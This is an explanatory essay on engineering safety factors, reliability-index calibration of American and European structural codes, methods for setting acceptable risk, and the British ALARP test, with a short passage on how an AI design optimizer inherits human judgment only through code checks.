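# Safety factors, design codes and acceptable-risk standards: the human judgment in them and what an AI designing to them inherits

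## What engineering codes decide and what they leave open

An engineering code is a published set of rules that a design must satisfy before an authority will let people build or use it. Committees of engineers write most codes, and governments give many of them the force of law. Codes for buildings, bridges, boilers and aircraft are mostly technical, covering things like how to calculate the wind load on a tower or how much force a bolt can take. But the people who write a code also have to decide how much risk others should live with and how much money to spend on reducing it, which they can't work out from mechanics alone. They usually write that decision into the code as a number.

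### Load, strength and the factor of safety

A steel rod hangs from a ceiling and holds up a piece of equipment weighing about a tonne. The *load* on the rod is the force it has to carry, here 10 kilonewtons (kN). Its *strength* is the largest force it can carry before it fails. Engineers define failure by naming a *limit state*, a condition such as yielding, buckling or excessive sway beyond which a structure counts as having failed. For the rod, the obvious limit state is yielding, the point at which steel stretches and does not spring back. The *factor of safety* is the required ratio of calculated strength to calculated load. If the code sets it at 2, the rod must be able to carry 20 kN without yielding.

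With ordinary structural steel, which yields at around 250 newtons per square millimeter, that takes 80 square millimeters of metal, or a rod about 10.1 mm across. In theory, half as much steel would carry the equipment. The other half is there because the equipment may be heavier than labeled, the steel may be weaker than certified, the rod may rust, someone may hang a second machine from it, or the engineer may have made a mistake.

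The 10 kN is a *nominal value* (European codes call it a characteristic value), a fixed figure that the designer must use because nobody knows in advance exactly what load the rod will carry. Most modern codes also split the single factor into *partial factors*, which are separate multipliers on each load and each strength. A code might have the designer multiply the load by 1.6 and count on only 0.8 of the strength. The rod then needs a strength of 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 kN, the same as before. Partial factors help when loads differ in kind, because the committee can put a larger multiplier on wind, which varies a great deal, than on the weight of a concrete floor, which hardly varies.

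A structure can also fail without breaking. A floor that sags enough to crack the plaster and jam the doors is no longer fit for use, and engineers treat this as a limit state of *serviceability*, separate from collapse. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sag limits of 1/250 of the span for a beam resting on two supports and 1/200 of the length for a cantilever, which is supported at one end only. A five-meter beam on two supports may therefore sag up to 20 mm. Designers have not always checked serviceability separately. According to Lancellotta's *Serviceability limit state*, civil engineers traditionally felt comfortable that a safety factor against collapse would also keep similar structures working properly under everyday loads.

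A figure like 2 comes mostly from experience and argument. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) finds it odd that engineers now compute loads and stresses to a precision of 0.01% and then add a margin of 50 to 100%. Such margins can also change. The British factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0 in the early twentieth century, but in 1939 the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for members in bending and 1.8 for members in direct tension, because the war had made steel scarce. Afterwards the lower figures seemed reasonable, and 1.7 became the factor for both (Teichgräber, *On the edge of structural code development*, 2024). The structural engineer Galambos describes such values as the profession's judgment of what assures safety most of the time.

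### Dimensions, outcomes and risks

The oldest way to put a judgment about safety into a rule is to state a dimension, which is called a *prescriptive rule*. The Roman architect Vitruvius wrote that the columns of a temple should stand two and a quarter diameters apart and rise nine and a half diameters high. These proportions were not based on a theory of strength and did not need to be. Teichgräber explains that the stone in such buildings carried a tenth or a hundredth of the stress that would crush it, so a temple's stability depended on its shape. Modern codes still contain prescriptive rules. One, which *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies to computer-generated buildings, requires the clear span of a beam to be at least four times its depth. Anyone with a tape measure can check such a rule without knowing the reason for it, but the rule holds only for structures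 like those it was written for. When medieval builders moved to new shapes, as in the Gothic churches, they often needed several attempts before one stayed up.

A *performance requirement* states an outcome and leaves the means open. Vrouwenvelder's *Reliability based structural design* cites ISO 2394, an international standard on structural reliability, which requires structures to be suited to their use throughout their working life "in an economic way". This broad wording gives the designer a lot of freedom, but someone still has to decide whether a particular building meets the requirement, and that decision is easy to dispute. The limit on a sagging beam is also a performance requirement, though a much narrower one. The designer may use any beam that sags no more than 20 mm.

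An *acceptable-risk standard* states how much risk may remain, either as a probability or through a cost test. American steel codes use a target reliability index, which measures how far strength exceeds load relative to the uncertainty in both. British safety law applies a cost test, requiring that risk be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

Engineers have long disagreed about whether a probability expresses safety better than a factor does. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper of 1961, argued for replacing the factor with the probability of failure, because load and strength both vary and a single value of their ratio therefore means little. Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, would keep both methods. They find probabilities useful for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure achieves,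 but say that in most applications too much is uncertain to calculate an objective probability of failure. This seems right for the hanging rod, at least. An engineer can estimate how much the strength of steel varies from batch to batch, but it is hard to estimate the probability that a tenant will hang a second machine from the rod.

In practice few designers handle probabilities at all. Teichgräber distinguishes three levels of code that bring probability in:

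- A risk-informed design weighs the chance that the whole system fails against the consequences. It gives the best balance between safety and material, and engineers rarely attempt it.
- A reliability-based design drops the consequences and aims only at a target probability of failure.
- A partial-factor design, by far the most common, replaces the probabilities with fixed values and multipliers that a committee has worked out beforehand.

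Each simplification saves work but loses some accuracy. Structures designed with partial factors meet the target reliability only on average, so some are safer than the target and others less safe. Designers also check each part of a structure separately and don't usually analyze the whole system.

### The judgments in a code

Code writers have to make value judgments. They decide which failures count when they list the limit states, and a failure missing from the list goes unchecked. They decide how likely each failure may be, and normally accept a much higher chance of a sagging floor than of a collapse. They also decide who bears the remaining risk. This is often someone other than the person who saves money by it, as when an owner spends less on steel and tenants and passers-by stand under it. Code writers also decide how much safety may cost, sometimes without saying so. The British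 committee of 1939 was fairly open about this when it gave up some margin to save steel.

Particular people decide what a code leaves open. In the United States, the *engineer of record* is the licensed engineer who is legally responsible for a design. An approving authority, such as a city's building department or an aviation regulator, reviews the design and approves or rejects it. Between them, they have to judge whether a clause fits an unusual building, whether the computer model resembles what the contractor will build, and whether the code's minimum is enough in this case. Luo and colleagues, who want to automate structural design, say the steps that depend most on professional judgment are turning the intent behind a design into numbers, interpreting clauses and reaching a verdict, and reconciling the results of different software.

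### Three ways of settling acceptable risk

The modern debate about how society should make such decisions began with a 1969 article in *Science* by Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. Starr argued that if people have lived with a technology for a long time, its accident statistics and economic benefits should show what balance of risk and benefit they accept. Economists call this approach *revealed preferences*. His best-known result was that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones they do not choose, such as the supply of electric power.

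Starr presented the analysis as exploratory, and others soon took it up. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, pointed to the main alternative, surveying people about their attitudes to risk. Psychologists who ran such surveys later in the 1970s found that respondents generally thought current risks were too high. This is a difficulty for Starr's method because people may put up with a risk only because they do not know about it or cannot avoid it, and the statistics look the same as if they had agreed to it.

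*Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 study by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (which became the book *Acceptable Risk* in 1981), sorts the available methods into three kinds. The first is *professional judgment*, in which technical experts devise a solution from their training and experience. Code committees often work this way, as does an engineer who adds steel because a connection looks too light.

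The second method is *bootstrapping*, which uses the past as a guide to what should be acceptable in the future. Examples include Starr's method and the common practice of keeping a safety factor because buildings designed with it have stood. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes that because most structures never collapse, their real reserves of strength are generally unknown. A thousand sound buildings are good evidence that the margin was large enough for buildings of that kind, but they don't show how much of it was necessary or which part of the calculation it came from.

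The third is *formal analysis*, in which the analyst models the decision, puts values on the possible outcomes and calculates the best choice. Cost-benefit analysis is the familiar example. One advantage is that critics can examine its assumptions, but someone has to supply a figure for everything that matters, including human lives.

Fischhoff and colleagues rated all three methods against seven objectives, including logical soundness, practicality and political acceptability, and found that none could reliably identify the most acceptable option. They concluded that "there is no single all-purpose number" for the risk a society accepts, because accepting a risk always means choosing one option over others, and the choice depends on which options are available. In many cases, how people define the problem determines the answer. Each method also tends to favor particular interests, so choosing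 a method is itself a political decision. Fischhoff and colleagues would not deny that a code committee still has to set some number. They advised using several methods together, admitting the value judgments, and involving the public.

Working codes mix the methods, though seldom deliberately. American steel engineers took a target from past practice and then used probability theory to apply it. British safety law includes a comparison of costs and risks, and aircraft certification depends heavily on expert judgment about how serious a given fault would be.

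### The code as a set of constraints

Designing a structure is partly an optimization problem, since a client wants a building that is safe and cheap. Teichgräber describes two stages, in which engineers optimize each structure within the constraints of a code and code writers optimize the code itself. Human engineers have always worked within such constraints, but they also bring other things to the job, such as memories of past failures and a license they could lose.

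An AI design system can be much closer to pure optimization. In the one that Jiang and colleagues built, a language model proposes changes to a building and a physics program calculates whether the result passes. The goal they set has a simple form:

minimize *c*(θ), subject to every code check on θ

Here θ is all the choices that make up a design, such as the number of walls and the width of the columns, and *c*(θ) is the design's cost, measured as the volume of concrete. Each check compares a calculated quantity with a limit from the code. For an upper limit, the margin is the limit minus the quantity, divided by the limit. For example, a beam that sags 18 mm where the code allows 20 mm has a margin of 0.1. A design passes if no margin is below zero.

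The checks are the only part of this formula that concerns safety. The language model may have picked up engineering habits from its training text, but those habits affect only what it proposes, and any proposal that passes the checks counts as acceptable. For such a system, the code is the only source of human judgment about how safe a building should be. This would be true in a stricter sense of an AI built without human models (representations of what people believe, want or would approve), as some AI safety researchers have proposed. Jiang and colleagues do not assume that the cheapest design to pass every check is as safe as the people who wrote the checks intended. Their ethics statement limits the system's certificate to compliance with the cited clauses under the stated analyses, and excludes "a building's safety", which still needs review by a licensed engineer.

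The cheapest design usually sits exactly on one or more of the limits. If every check had some margin left, the system could remove a little material from some part and get a cheaper design that still passed. For the hanging rod, the search ends at 80 square millimeters, where the strength is exactly 20 kN. If rods come only in whole-millimeter diameters, the search stops slightly above the limit, at 11 mm, because a 10 mm rod holds only 19.6 kN and an 11 mm rod holds 23.8 kN. Jiang and colleagues' system chooses column widths in steps of 50 mm, and with everything else fixed, the cheapest column is the smallest that passes.

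When there are more dimensions to choose, a design can reach more limits at once. Papalambros (1993), in *Remarks on Sufficiency of Constraint-Bound Solutions in Optimal-Design*, notes that in early models of a design problem, the best solution often lies on as many limits as there are quantities to choose. For a beam whose width and depth are both free, such a solution is the point where two limits cross, such as those on stress and sag, and any small change that saved more material would break at least one of them.

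## How American steel design turned past practice into a reliability target

American engineers once designed steel buildings with a single factor of safety, and nobody knew what chance of failure it left. Starting in 1969, a small group of researchers worked out how to replace it with partial factors chosen to achieve a stated level of reliability. They took that level from existing practice.

### The single factor

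Under the older method, *allowable-stress design*, an engineer calculated the stress in each member under everyday loads and kept it below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the steel yields. A limit of 60% of the yield stress, for example, implies a safety factor of 5/3. In NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, Bruce Ellingwood, who led the move away from this method, writes that no one knew the risk of failure for such a structure, and that the 5/3 "simply represented a value judgment" by the people who wrote the standard, based on past experience. Safety factors generally fell over the twentieth century.

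Steel shortages explain part of the fall in safety factors. Britain cut the factor for reinforcing steel during the war without any new discovery about the steel's strength, and afterward the factor settled at 1.7 instead of returning to 2.0. In the United States, the War Production Board's *National Emergency Specifications for the Design of Reinforced Concrete Buildings* (1942) required designers to choose details that used as little reinforcing steel as possible.

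Engineers usually judged a safety factor by its record. In *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972), Galambos applied this reasoning to the design specification that the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) had published since 1921. From "the lack of any serious and consistent complaints", Galambos concluded that the chance of failure under the specification must be at least acceptable. But a lack of complaints can't show how much of the margin is necessary. A British engineer could have used the same argument to defend a factor of 2.0 before the war and 1.7 after it.

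A single factor also protects some structures much better than others. In an example from the National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory now called NIST, a wall's weight produces 4 units of compression at its base and the wind produces 5 units of tension. The net tension is 1 unit, so if the material can take 2, the factor of safety is 2. But a wind that produces just 20% more tension, 6 units, raises the net tension to 2 and brings the wall to its limit. Engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England. Using separate factors for wind and weight makes the effect easy to account for, because the designer can increase the wind tension and reduce the helpful compression before calculating the net tension.

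### The reliability index

To choose separate factors sensibly, the researchers relied on the reliability index, β.

A member has a strength *R*, and the loads produce a force or bending in it called the load effect, *Q*. Both vary, so each has a mean and a spread around it. The member fails when *R* is less than *Q*, which means that the ratio *R*/*Q* is below 1 and its natural logarithm, ln(*R*/*Q*), is below zero. The logarithm is convenient because it turns the ratio into a difference, ln *R* − ln *Q*.

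The mean of ln(*R*/*Q*) is approximately ln(mean *R* / mean *Q*). For the spread, engineers use the *coefficient of variation*, *V*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If *V* is small (below about 0.3), the standard deviation of ln *R* is close to *V*_R, and that of ln *Q* is close to *V*_Q. When strength and load vary independently, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the standard deviation of ln(*R*/*Q*) is √(*V*_R² + *V*_Q²). Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

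β = ln(mean *R* / mean *Q*) / √(*V*_R² + *V*_Q²)

β is therefore the number of standard deviations between an average member and failure. A designer can raise it by adding steel, but better knowledge raises it too. If the mean strength is 1.8 times the mean load and the combined uncertainty is 0.17, β is about 3.5. If the uncertainty were only 0.12, the same beam under the same load would have a β of 4.9, although its factor of safety would not have changed.

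### One beam under three sets of rules

In *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), Galambos worked through the example of a steel beam on three supports, with two spans of 28 feet (8.5 m) each. The beam carries the floor's own weight, the *dead load*, of 57.5 pounds per square foot, and the weight of people and furniture, the *live load*, for which the code specifies 50 pounds per square foot. A large floor is rarely crowded all over, so the proposed rules let the designer reduce the live load to 30 pounds per square foot.

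For this beam, *R* and *Q* are both bending moments, which measure how strongly a load bends the beam. The dead load produces a mean moment of about 176 kilonewton-meters (kN·m) and the live load about 88, for a total of 264. The dead load has a *V* of 0.10, and the live load, which is much harder to predict, has a *V* of 0.25. The total has a *V* of 0.11 when the two are combined and weighted by their sizes.

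The mean strength of a steel beam is 1.11 times its nominal strength, which is the product of three average ratios. In 41 tests, beams of this kind carried on average 6% more than theory predicted (1.06). The steel yields on average 5% above its specified stress (1.05), and the dimensions are right on average (1.00). The coefficients of variation of these ratios (0.07, 0.10 and 0.05) combine to give a coefficient of variation for the strength, *V*_R, of 0.13. Galambos acknowledged some judgment in these figures and called them the best that a number of experienced people could come up with.

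When Galambos calculated the strength of the beam, however, the multiplier was 1.17 and not 1.11. This looks like a slip, since a table later in the same paper also gives 1.11. It raises each β by about 0.3 but does not change how the designs compare:

| Design rules | Weight of the beam chosen | β as published (1.17) | β with 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic (allowable stress) | 92 kg per meter | 5.6 | 5.3 |
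| Plastic | 74 kg per meter | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| New format | 74 kg per meter | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Under the elastic rules with the 1.11 multiplier, for instance, the mean strength is 650 kN·m. The natural logarithm of 650/264 is 0.90, and dividing it by the combined uncertainty of 0.17 gives 5.3.

The elastic rules produce a heavier beam because they require the stress at the most highly stressed point, over the middle support, to stay below about two-thirds of yield. But steel is ductile. When the section over the support yields, it keeps carrying its share, and the rest of the beam takes any further load. The beam collapses only after other sections have yielded too. *Plastic design* counts this reserve and then multiplies all the loads by 1.7. Most of the extra safety in the elastic design therefore came from a cautious model of the beam and was not reflected in the stated factor. Engineers call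 such a margin *hidden safety*.

The new format, *load and resistance factor design* (LRFD), also takes the reserve into account. Designers multiply the dead load by 1.2 and the live load by 1.6, and count on only 0.85 of the nominal strength. For this beam, LRFD gives the same steel section as plastic design and uses almost a fifth less steel than the elastic rules required.

### The calibration of 1979 and 1980

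Galambos and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis had been working on the new format for steel since 1969. The load factors were the hardest part, because the wind on a building doesn't depend on whether its frame is steel or concrete. If the committees for steel, concrete and timber had each chosen their own load factors, an engineer designing a building with concrete floors on a steel frame would have needed two sets. Leaders of the profession agreed that one set of load factors should apply to every material and be placed in the national standard for loads, then called A58 and now ASCE 7.

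Ellingwood took on the job in 1978. Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell joined him at the National Bureau of Standards in the summer of 1979. The Bureau published their work in June 1980 as Special Publication 577. Their method of choosing factors is called *calibration*.

The team began by collecting statistics. The A58 subcommittees supplied most of the data on loads, and the data on materials came from published research. The 50-year maximum wind load, for example, had a mean of 0.78 times its nominal value and a *V* of 0.37. For earthquakes, *V* was above 1. Where data were missing, the team relied on professional judgment. One method they described was to ask what range an experienced engineer would expect and calculate a standard deviation from it.

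They then calculated β for typical members designed to the codes of the time, using a more refined method than the formula above. The results in the National Bureau of Standards publication varied a great deal:

| Member and main loads | β under the codes of 1979 |
|---|---|
| Inspected brick wall, dead and live load | 7.4 |
| The same wall, uninspected | 4.7 |
| Factory-made prestressed concrete beam, dead and live load | 3.6 |
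| Simple steel beam supporting a large floor, dead and live load | 3.1 |
| Steel tension member (yielding), dead and live load | 2.5 |
| Steel beam, dead load and wind | 2.1 |
| Concrete beam in shear with minimum reinforcement, dead and live load | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in Los Angeles, earthquake | 1.5 |

Many common beams and columns had values between 2.5 and 3.0, and the profession generally agreed that those designs were satisfactory. The team then set the targets at 3.0 for dead load combined with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes.

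The last step was to find factors that would hit the targets. For any mix of loads, the team could calculate the nominal strength that gives exactly the target β. They could also calculate the strength that a fixed set of factors would require, such as (1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load) ÷ 0.85. No fixed set hits the target for every mix, so they looked for the set that came closest overall:

minimize Σ *p*ᵢ (*R*ᵢ,target − *R*ᵢ,code)²

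Here *i* runs over the mixes of loads, and the weight *p*ᵢ is how common the team thought each mix was. For steel, they gave the most weight (35%) to members whose live load is twice their dead load. For concrete, which is heavier, they gave 45% to members whose live load is half their dead load. The publication describes these weights as best estimates that do not rest on extensive data. Squaring the difference is also a judgment, because it treats a design that is too weak as no worse than one that is too strong by the same amount. The team knew they could penalize weak designs more heavily but preferred a simple function for a first attempt.

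The load factors also had to be ones that engineers would use. The best factor for dead load was about 1.10, because designers know the weight of a building quite accurately, but the team set it at 1.2 because they doubted that the profession would accept such a low value. With that factor fixed, the best live-load factors for beams ranged from about 1.6 for reinforced concrete with one grade of reinforcement to 2.1 for steel. The team wanted a single factor for both live load and snow. They considered 1.6 and 1.7 and chose 1.6, which left the committees for each material a little more room to set their own strength factors.

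Those committees could aim for a different β. The draft for steel that Galambos described in 1981 set β at roughly 3.0 for members and roughly 4.0 for connectors, such as bolts and welds. The higher value for connectors again followed tradition, as engineers had always given connections a larger factor of safety.

With a strength factor of 0.85, a typical steel roof beam under the new rules needed to be about 4% stronger than before, and a typical floor beam could be about 4% weaker. The team wrote that the new rules should lead to designs that were "essentially the same, in an overall sense" as those of accepted practice. The new rules made reliability more consistent across different loads, narrowing the range of β for typical steel beams from 2.1–3.1 to 2.5–3.0. The factors entered the A58 standard in 1982 and AISC's specification in 1986, and according to NIST they remained essentially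 unchanged through the 1998 edition of the load standard.

### What the probabilities mean

If ln(*R*/*Q*) follows a normal distribution, the bell curve of statistics, each β corresponds to a probability of failure:

*P* = Φ(−β)

where Φ(−β) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. A β of 3.0 corresponds to about 1 in 740 over 50 years, 2.5 to about 1 in 160, and 1.75 to about 1 in 25. Each extra unit of β makes failure very roughly ten times less likely.

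If these numbers were real frequencies, 1 beam in 740 would fail every 50 years. A large office building can have thousands of beams, so most such buildings would lose several. This is one reason the Bureau's team called the probabilities *notional*. The team said they are useful at best for comparing designs.

The result depends heavily on parts of the distributions that nobody has measured. Failures happen when an unusually weak member meets an unusually heavy load, and the data mostly describe ordinary members and ordinary loads. The method of calculation matters too. The Bureau's publication calculates β for one steel beam, from one set of data, in several ways that researchers had used. The answers range from 3.97 to 5.26, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 28,000 and less than 1 in 10 million. Engineers can still compare two designs as long as they treat both in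 the same way.

The calculation also covers only individual members, so it leaves out the help a weak beam gets from the members around it and from walls the engineer did not count as part of the structure. It leaves out mistakes as well. Galambos warned readers in 1981 not to confuse the notional figures with actual structural failures, which he attributed to errors and omissions.

### The targets in current codes

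The current American load standard, ASCE 7-22, still multiplies dead load by 1.2 and live load by 1.6. For an ordinary building, it sets a target β of 3.0 over 50 years if a failure would be gradual and stay local. The target rises to 3.5 if the failure would be sudden or widespread, and to 4.0 if it would be both. Earthquakes have separate targets. The 3.0 that the 1979 team took from existing steel and concrete beams is still the basic American target, but the standard now adjusts it for the consequences of a failure.

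European codes adopted explicit targets at around the same time. Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, finds no formal targets in any code before 1970. The European standard EN 1990 sets a β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, 3.3 where the consequences of failure are small and 4.3 where they are large. Vrouwenvelder lists economics, human safety, the environment and calibration to previous codes as grounds for such targets.

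The European β of 3.8 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000, almost twenty times lower than the American figure. The two figures rest on different statistics for loads and strengths, so they don't show that European buildings are almost twenty times safer. A committee that assumes a wider spread in wind loads will calculate a lower β for the same building.

Designs do not reliably reach the European target. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, tested the draft of the revised European standards on 810 design situations. The draft offers three rules for combining loads, and each country chooses one. The average β was 3.74 under one rule, and 3.51 and 3.48 under the others. Even under the rule with the highest average, individual values ran from 2.4 to 4.5, partly because the draft multiplies wind, snow and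 floor loads by the same 1.5 although their uncertainties differ. When Köhler and colleagues gave each load its own factor, the best values were 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for floor loads, while the factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19. The spread in β fell by almost half. They think the present unevenness wastes material.

Their reasoning about whether the lower averages are safe enough is much like Galambos's in 1972. European countries have used all three rules for about twenty years and nobody has reported higher failure rates, so the buildings seem to perform acceptably.

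### Whether past practice can justify a target

Calibration keeps the existing level of safety whether or not that level was right. Fischhoff and colleagues would class it as bootstrapping, and like Starr's method it can't distinguish risks people agreed to from risks they only put up with. The 1979 survey also showed that existing practice had no single level of safety to copy. A brick wall with a β of 7.4 and a concrete beam with a β of 2.0 were both accepted practice, so the team had to decide which values to follow, and they chose the most common ones.

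The clearest case is the lower target for wind, a β of 2.5 in 1980, which grew out of a nineteenth-century custom. Older codes let designers raise the allowable stress by a third when wind was among the loads, and the Bureau's publication attributes the lower β to this practice. The origin of the increase was something of a puzzle even to engineers. In a letter in *The 1/3 Stress Increase*, Loper (2004) recalls a 1977 article on the "mysterious" increase, which traced its history back to construction in 1896.

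The team openly acknowledged this problem. They challenged the profession to show that the usual wind and earthquake calculations were more cautious than they looked, show that the safety level for ordinary loads was higher than necessary, explain why a lower level was right for wind and earthquakes, or raise that lower level. They saw arguments for and against all four options and said that a technical report was not the place to settle the matter. Meanwhile, they kept the lower targets because structures did not seem to be having problems and many things that help a building resist wind are hard to calculate.

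That is a reasonable defense of calibration as a first step, though it doesn't show that 3.0 is the right number. Codes change slowly because a mistake in one affects every building designed to it, and a target far from existing practice would have relied entirely on statistics the team did not fully trust.

There is another way to set a target, which is to calculate the one that costs least overall. In Vrouwenvelder's simplified version, the total cost of a structure is

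*C* = *C*₀ + *C*₁*X* + *n* *C*_f *P*, with *P* = e^(−*X*/*a*)

*X* is the amount of strength that the designer provides, *C*₁ is the price of each extra unit of it, *C*_f is the cost of a failure, *P* is the yearly probability of failure, *n* is the number of years, and *a* describes how slowly *P* falls as strength increases. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest probability of failure:

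*P* = *a* *C*₁ / (*n* *C*_f)

The target should be stricter where adding safety costs little or a failure would cost a lot. On this view, a target of 3.0 for every ordinary beam can't be quite right, because the price of extra strength differs between kinds of member. As in any formal analysis, someone still has to put a value on the lives lost and include it in *C*_f. A calibrated target also implies such a value but doesn't state it.

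### Human error

Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, reviewed 216 publications and report that many studies attribute 60 to 90% of structural failures to human error. They treat the figure with some caution because investigators often stop at a mistake without asking what led to it, such as a tight budget or bad planning. Even so, the calculation of β leaves out human error, which may be the main cause of failures. Partial factors cover variation in materials, dimensions and loads and the inaccuracy of models, but not an engineer who forgets a load or a contractor who leaves out half the bolts.

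Thorburn and MacArthur, writing as the European codes were being introduced, thought that too much attention to partial factors hides the greatest danger to the public, which is gross error in design or construction. In their opinion, adjusting the factors affects economy and everyday performance.

Galambos replied that the old rules also left out human error, and that other controls have to guard against it. These include independent design checks and site inspections. Vrouwenvelder likewise notes that present practice supplements the reliability calculation with quality assurance and *robustness design*, which aims to keep a local failure from spreading. Researchers have tried to include human error in the calculation itself, for example by widening the distributions of load and strength or by adding limit states that only a mistake could produce. Ren and colleagues say that structural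 engineers rarely do this in practice.

A margin helps against errors only up to a certain size, as Galambos's beam shows. With the 1.11 multiplier, the lighter beam has a β of 3.2. If a mistake takes away 10% of its strength, β falls to 2.6, which is still above the target for wind. If a mistake takes away half, the beam's average strength is less than the average load, and the notional chance of failure is about 80%. For the heavier beam designed to the old elastic rules, losing half its strength would leave a notional chance of failure of about 11%. By the standard of the reliability calculation, most of the heavier beam's extra steel was unnecessary, but it would have made a badly built floor much safer.

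### Dangers without a probability

Doorn and Hansson argue more broadly that safety factors are indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability, such as human error, a new kind of use, a flaw in the accepted theory, or a form of decay that no one has seen yet. In *Safe Design* (2006), Hansson had already made this point about safe design in general, and added that designers may bear some responsibility for how people later use or misuse what they design.

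The 1961 paper that proposed replacing the factor with a probability of failure took the opposite view, calling that probability the "only rational quantitative measure" of safety. Without probabilities, nobody would have noticed that a brick wall and a concrete beam designed to accepted codes had such different margins. But a probability covers only what someone has put into the calculation, and 20% of spare strength can help against a danger that nobody thought of.

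Doorn and Hansson's position gives no way to choose the size of the factor. If the danger is unknown, 2.0 is as easy to defend as 1.7. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell make a more modest claim, that such a rule is a method for making decisions, not a test of whether a decision is right. People use it because it is simple and because they can't or won't wait for complete data. A factor can then be reasonable to use even though no one can prove it correct.

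Calibration preserved some of this protection without anyone having to calculate it. Buildings designed to the codes the team surveyed had mostly survived mistakes and misuse. Factors that reproduce the proportions of those buildings also reproduce much of their tolerance for mistakes. This works as long as people go on designing, checking and building in much the same way. If mistakes became more common, or designers began to make different ones, the calculated β would still be 3.0, but the real risk would be higher.

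## How British law weighs risk against cost

An American engineer whose beam meets the steel code can stop adding steel, because a committee has already decided how much safety is enough. British workplace law leaves more of that decision to whoever creates the risk. They must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which depends partly on what further reduction would cost.

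### Edwards v National Coal Board

The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case. The side of an underground road in a mine had given way and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines. Mining law required the Board to keep such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The court found for the widow because the Board had not shown that securing the road would have been unreasonable.

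The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces most workplace safety law in Britain, still quotes two of the judges in its guidance to inspectors. Lord Justice Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales on which the mine owner weighs the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner need not make the sacrifice if he can show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant in comparison.

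The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 applies the same idea to almost every workplace. Employers must protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test as ALARP. In court, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls such duties goal-based rather than prescriptive.

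In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a safety measure is worth buying only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under gross disproportion, the employer may have to buy it even if the costs are higher. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, gives two easy cases: spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to save five workers from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most real cases are harder. The employer's ability to pay never counts, so a struggling firm has to meet the same standard as a rich one.

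### The limits of tolerable risk

Asquith gave no figures for weighing risk against cost, but HSE added some after a dispute about nuclear power. Fingleton (2025) recounts in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992), and extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

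HSE divides risks into three regions. Risks in the *unacceptable* region are too high whatever the benefits, and the activity must change or stop. Those in the *tolerable* region may continue if they are ALARP. Those in the *broadly acceptable* region are so low that regulators do not normally press for further reductions. HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". Society puts up with a tolerable risk in return for some benefit, and individuals may still object to having it imposed on them.

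| Boundary | Chance per year | Where HSE got it |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's death: unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | About the most that British workers in dangerous jobs ordinarily accepted |
| Death of a member of the public: unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth of the limit for workers, because others impose the risk |
| Anyone's death: broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | Tiny beside the average chance of dying from any cause, about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime |
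| One accident killing 50 or more: unacceptable above | 1 in 5,000 | The risk that the authorities had tolerated from the refineries and gas stores at Canvey Island, on the Thames |

The limit for workers was calibrated to past practice, like the American target for steel beams. The limit for the public is one-tenth of that, a ratio that reflects a value judgment and the convenience of a round number. The public limit also happened to be close to the risk of dying on British roads, where about 5,000 people a year were killed in the late 1980s, or roughly 1 in 11,000 of the population.

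Workplaces have become safer since the limits were set, but the limits have not changed. HSE now puts the average worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident at less than 1 in 100,000, which is less than a hundredth of the limit. The upper limits therefore rarely determine whether a risk is acceptable, and most of the argument is about what is reasonably practicable below them.

The criterion for accidents with many deaths covers only one size of accident. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, for sites that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals, extended it by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths should be ten times as rare. An accident killing 500 or more would then be unacceptable if it were more likely than 1 in 50,000 a year. This gives large accidents no weight beyond their number of deaths, although HSE believes that people object more to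 one accident that kills ten than to ten accidents that kill one each.

### Good practice first

In most cases, an inspector compares what the employer does with *relevant good practice*, and nobody does a calculation. Relevant good practice means the controls that HSE already recognizes as satisfying the law for that kind of risk. HSE settles on these controls in discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and other government departments. An employer who wants to do something different has to show that it works at least as well.

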